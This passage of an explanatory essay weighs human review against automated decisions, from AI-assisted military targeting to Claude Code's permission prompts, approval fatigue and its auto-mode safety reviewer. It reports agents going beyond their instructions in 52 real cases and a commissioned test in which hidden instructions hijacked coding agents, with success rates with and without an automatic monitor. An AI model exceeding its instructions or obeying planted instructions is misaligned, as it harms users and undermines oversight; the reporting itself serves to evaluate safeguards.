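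According to Fortune (2024), the officers told Abraham that they spent only seconds on each person because the list was so long and most people on it mattered so little. Fortune could not verify the account because the sources were anonymous. One officer recalled superiors shouting for more targets. The article, reposted in part as Lifeboat Foundation's *‘Lavender’*, also cites a book by an Israeli intelligence commander that describes people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Nobody has produced a written quota, but pressure for more targets explains the 20 seconds better than any deadline does.

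The Israeli army disputes this account. According to GZERO Media, it told CNN that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. It has also described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If they do, the 20 seconds may have been only the last step of a longer check. Records of how long analysts spent on each target could settle the question, but the army has not published them.

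American targeting in the 2026 war with Iran raises a similar question, with less public evidence. News organisations reported that US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that AI tools helped to find and rank them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that people would always make the final decision, but that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. The strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have chosen most of the targets months before.

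An attacker may need to hit many targets at once to achieve surprise, but planners don't have to check them all at once. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed many children. According to press reports, a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated target data. It is unclear whether AI had any part in choosing the target. Because the school was a fixed site, planners had time before the war to compare the old data with recent images.

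### Permission requests from AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents make a similar choice between checking each decision and getting more done, usually with much less at stake. Anthropic studied its programming agent, Claude Code, and found that experienced users switch approval off more often than beginners. It published more detailed figures in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

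| Behaviour of Claude Code users | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission requests they approve | 97% |
| Proposed plans they reject | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that start with approval switched off | 25% |
| Users who have ever switched approval off or told the agent to stop asking about commands | 62% |

Anthropic attributes the high approval rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. The rate alone is weak evidence for this, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

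Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session of a coding study with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused the command in only 13.6% of cases. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Programmers protecting their own files may do better, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain without fatigue.

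CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports Anthropic's finding that agents' longest stretches of unattended work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. But the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, according to a summary of the same study on jc-aiwiki.

People seem to switch approval prompts off mainly because they interrupt work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval. Suppose an agent asks 20 times during a task, and its user checks the screen every ten minutes. Each request waits five minutes on average, which adds 100 minutes to the task, although the user may spend less than two minutes deciding on all 20. An assistant who sat at the screen and answered the requests could remove almost all of that delay.

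Tedium is another reason to automate approvals. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* didn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". He usually runs three or four sessions in parallel but goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams, which suggests he skips approval where he thinks mistakes would do little harm. Growing trust may also play a part, and Anthropic suggests that some users are adjusting the product to their taste as they get to know it.

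There is also some evidence that cost is a reason to automate decisions. Business users of auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Auto mode may not cause the whole difference, because more productive programmers may be more likely to choose it. Almost none of this evidence involves real urgency. An agent repairing a broken website or containing an intrusion may face a real deadline, but most programming can wait an hour or so for a person to respond.

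Anthropic automated approvals in Claude Code to address approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a fast filter first checks any action that could do real damage. If the filter flags the action, an AI model reasons about it before the software blocks or allows it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

In the experiment, this software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. But an earlier version missed 17% when Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The company, which has an interest in selling agents that run for longer, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

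OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' agents with hidden instructions meant to hijack them. Against one OpenAI model, 19% of the attacks succeeded without review and 6% with it. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but they almost never succeeded without it either, so the test is more informative about the value of OpenAI's reviewer than of Anthropic's.

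The users' behaviour suggests another remedy, which is to ask them fewer, more important questions. They reject plans 13 times as often as single commands. Some of those rejections are probably just requests for changes, but they still show that people read the plans. A user who approves one plan and then answers two or three questions about irreversible steps may provide more control than one who clicks through a hundred requests.

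### Good reasons to automate high volumes

Having many decisions to make can be a very good reason to automate them. People tire, as the testers did, but Anthropic's software blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. Software can also cover cases that nobody would otherwise look at. Automated insulin pumps adjust doses while parents sleep, and security software can isolate computers in response to alerts that would otherwise go unread until morning.

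Some services would not be provided at all if they weren't automated. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 720,000 hours a day. If captioning an hour of video by hand takes five hours, captioning all of it would take 450,000 people working eight-hour days. Automatic captions contain mistakes, but without them deaf viewers would have no captions for most of those videos.

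Governments can also use data-matching to help people. Since 2022, most eligible households in England and Wales have received the Warm Home Discount, £150 off a winter energy bill, without applying for it. The government finds them by comparing benefit records with energy companies' customer lists. A mistaken payment costs the scheme £150, which is less serious than a mistaken debt notice that can leave someone without money for food.

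An organisation can make all these arguments openly on grounds of cost and coverage. If it calls the decisions urgent instead, it hides its other options. It can automate only the decisions that favour the person concerned, as Cigna could have done. It can also make fewer decisions or let people wait longer, though a long wait for a benefit payment also does harm.

It can also have people check a sample. If the website's reviewers look at a random 1% of its million daily posts, the work takes about 83 hours a day, which requires 12 people instead of 1,200. If the software is wrong about 10% of the time, one day's sample would measure that error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The reviewers would miss most individual mistakes, but they could find a faulty rule within days and stop using it.

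Human review also looks less expensive when the cost of mistakes is included. Cigna's clients and the Australian government stood to gain from the savings, while patients and benefit recipients were affected by most of the errors. Robodebt's A$475 million in compensation comes to about A$1,100 for each of the 433,000 people, enough to have paid for about 18 hours of staff time on every case at A$60 an hour.
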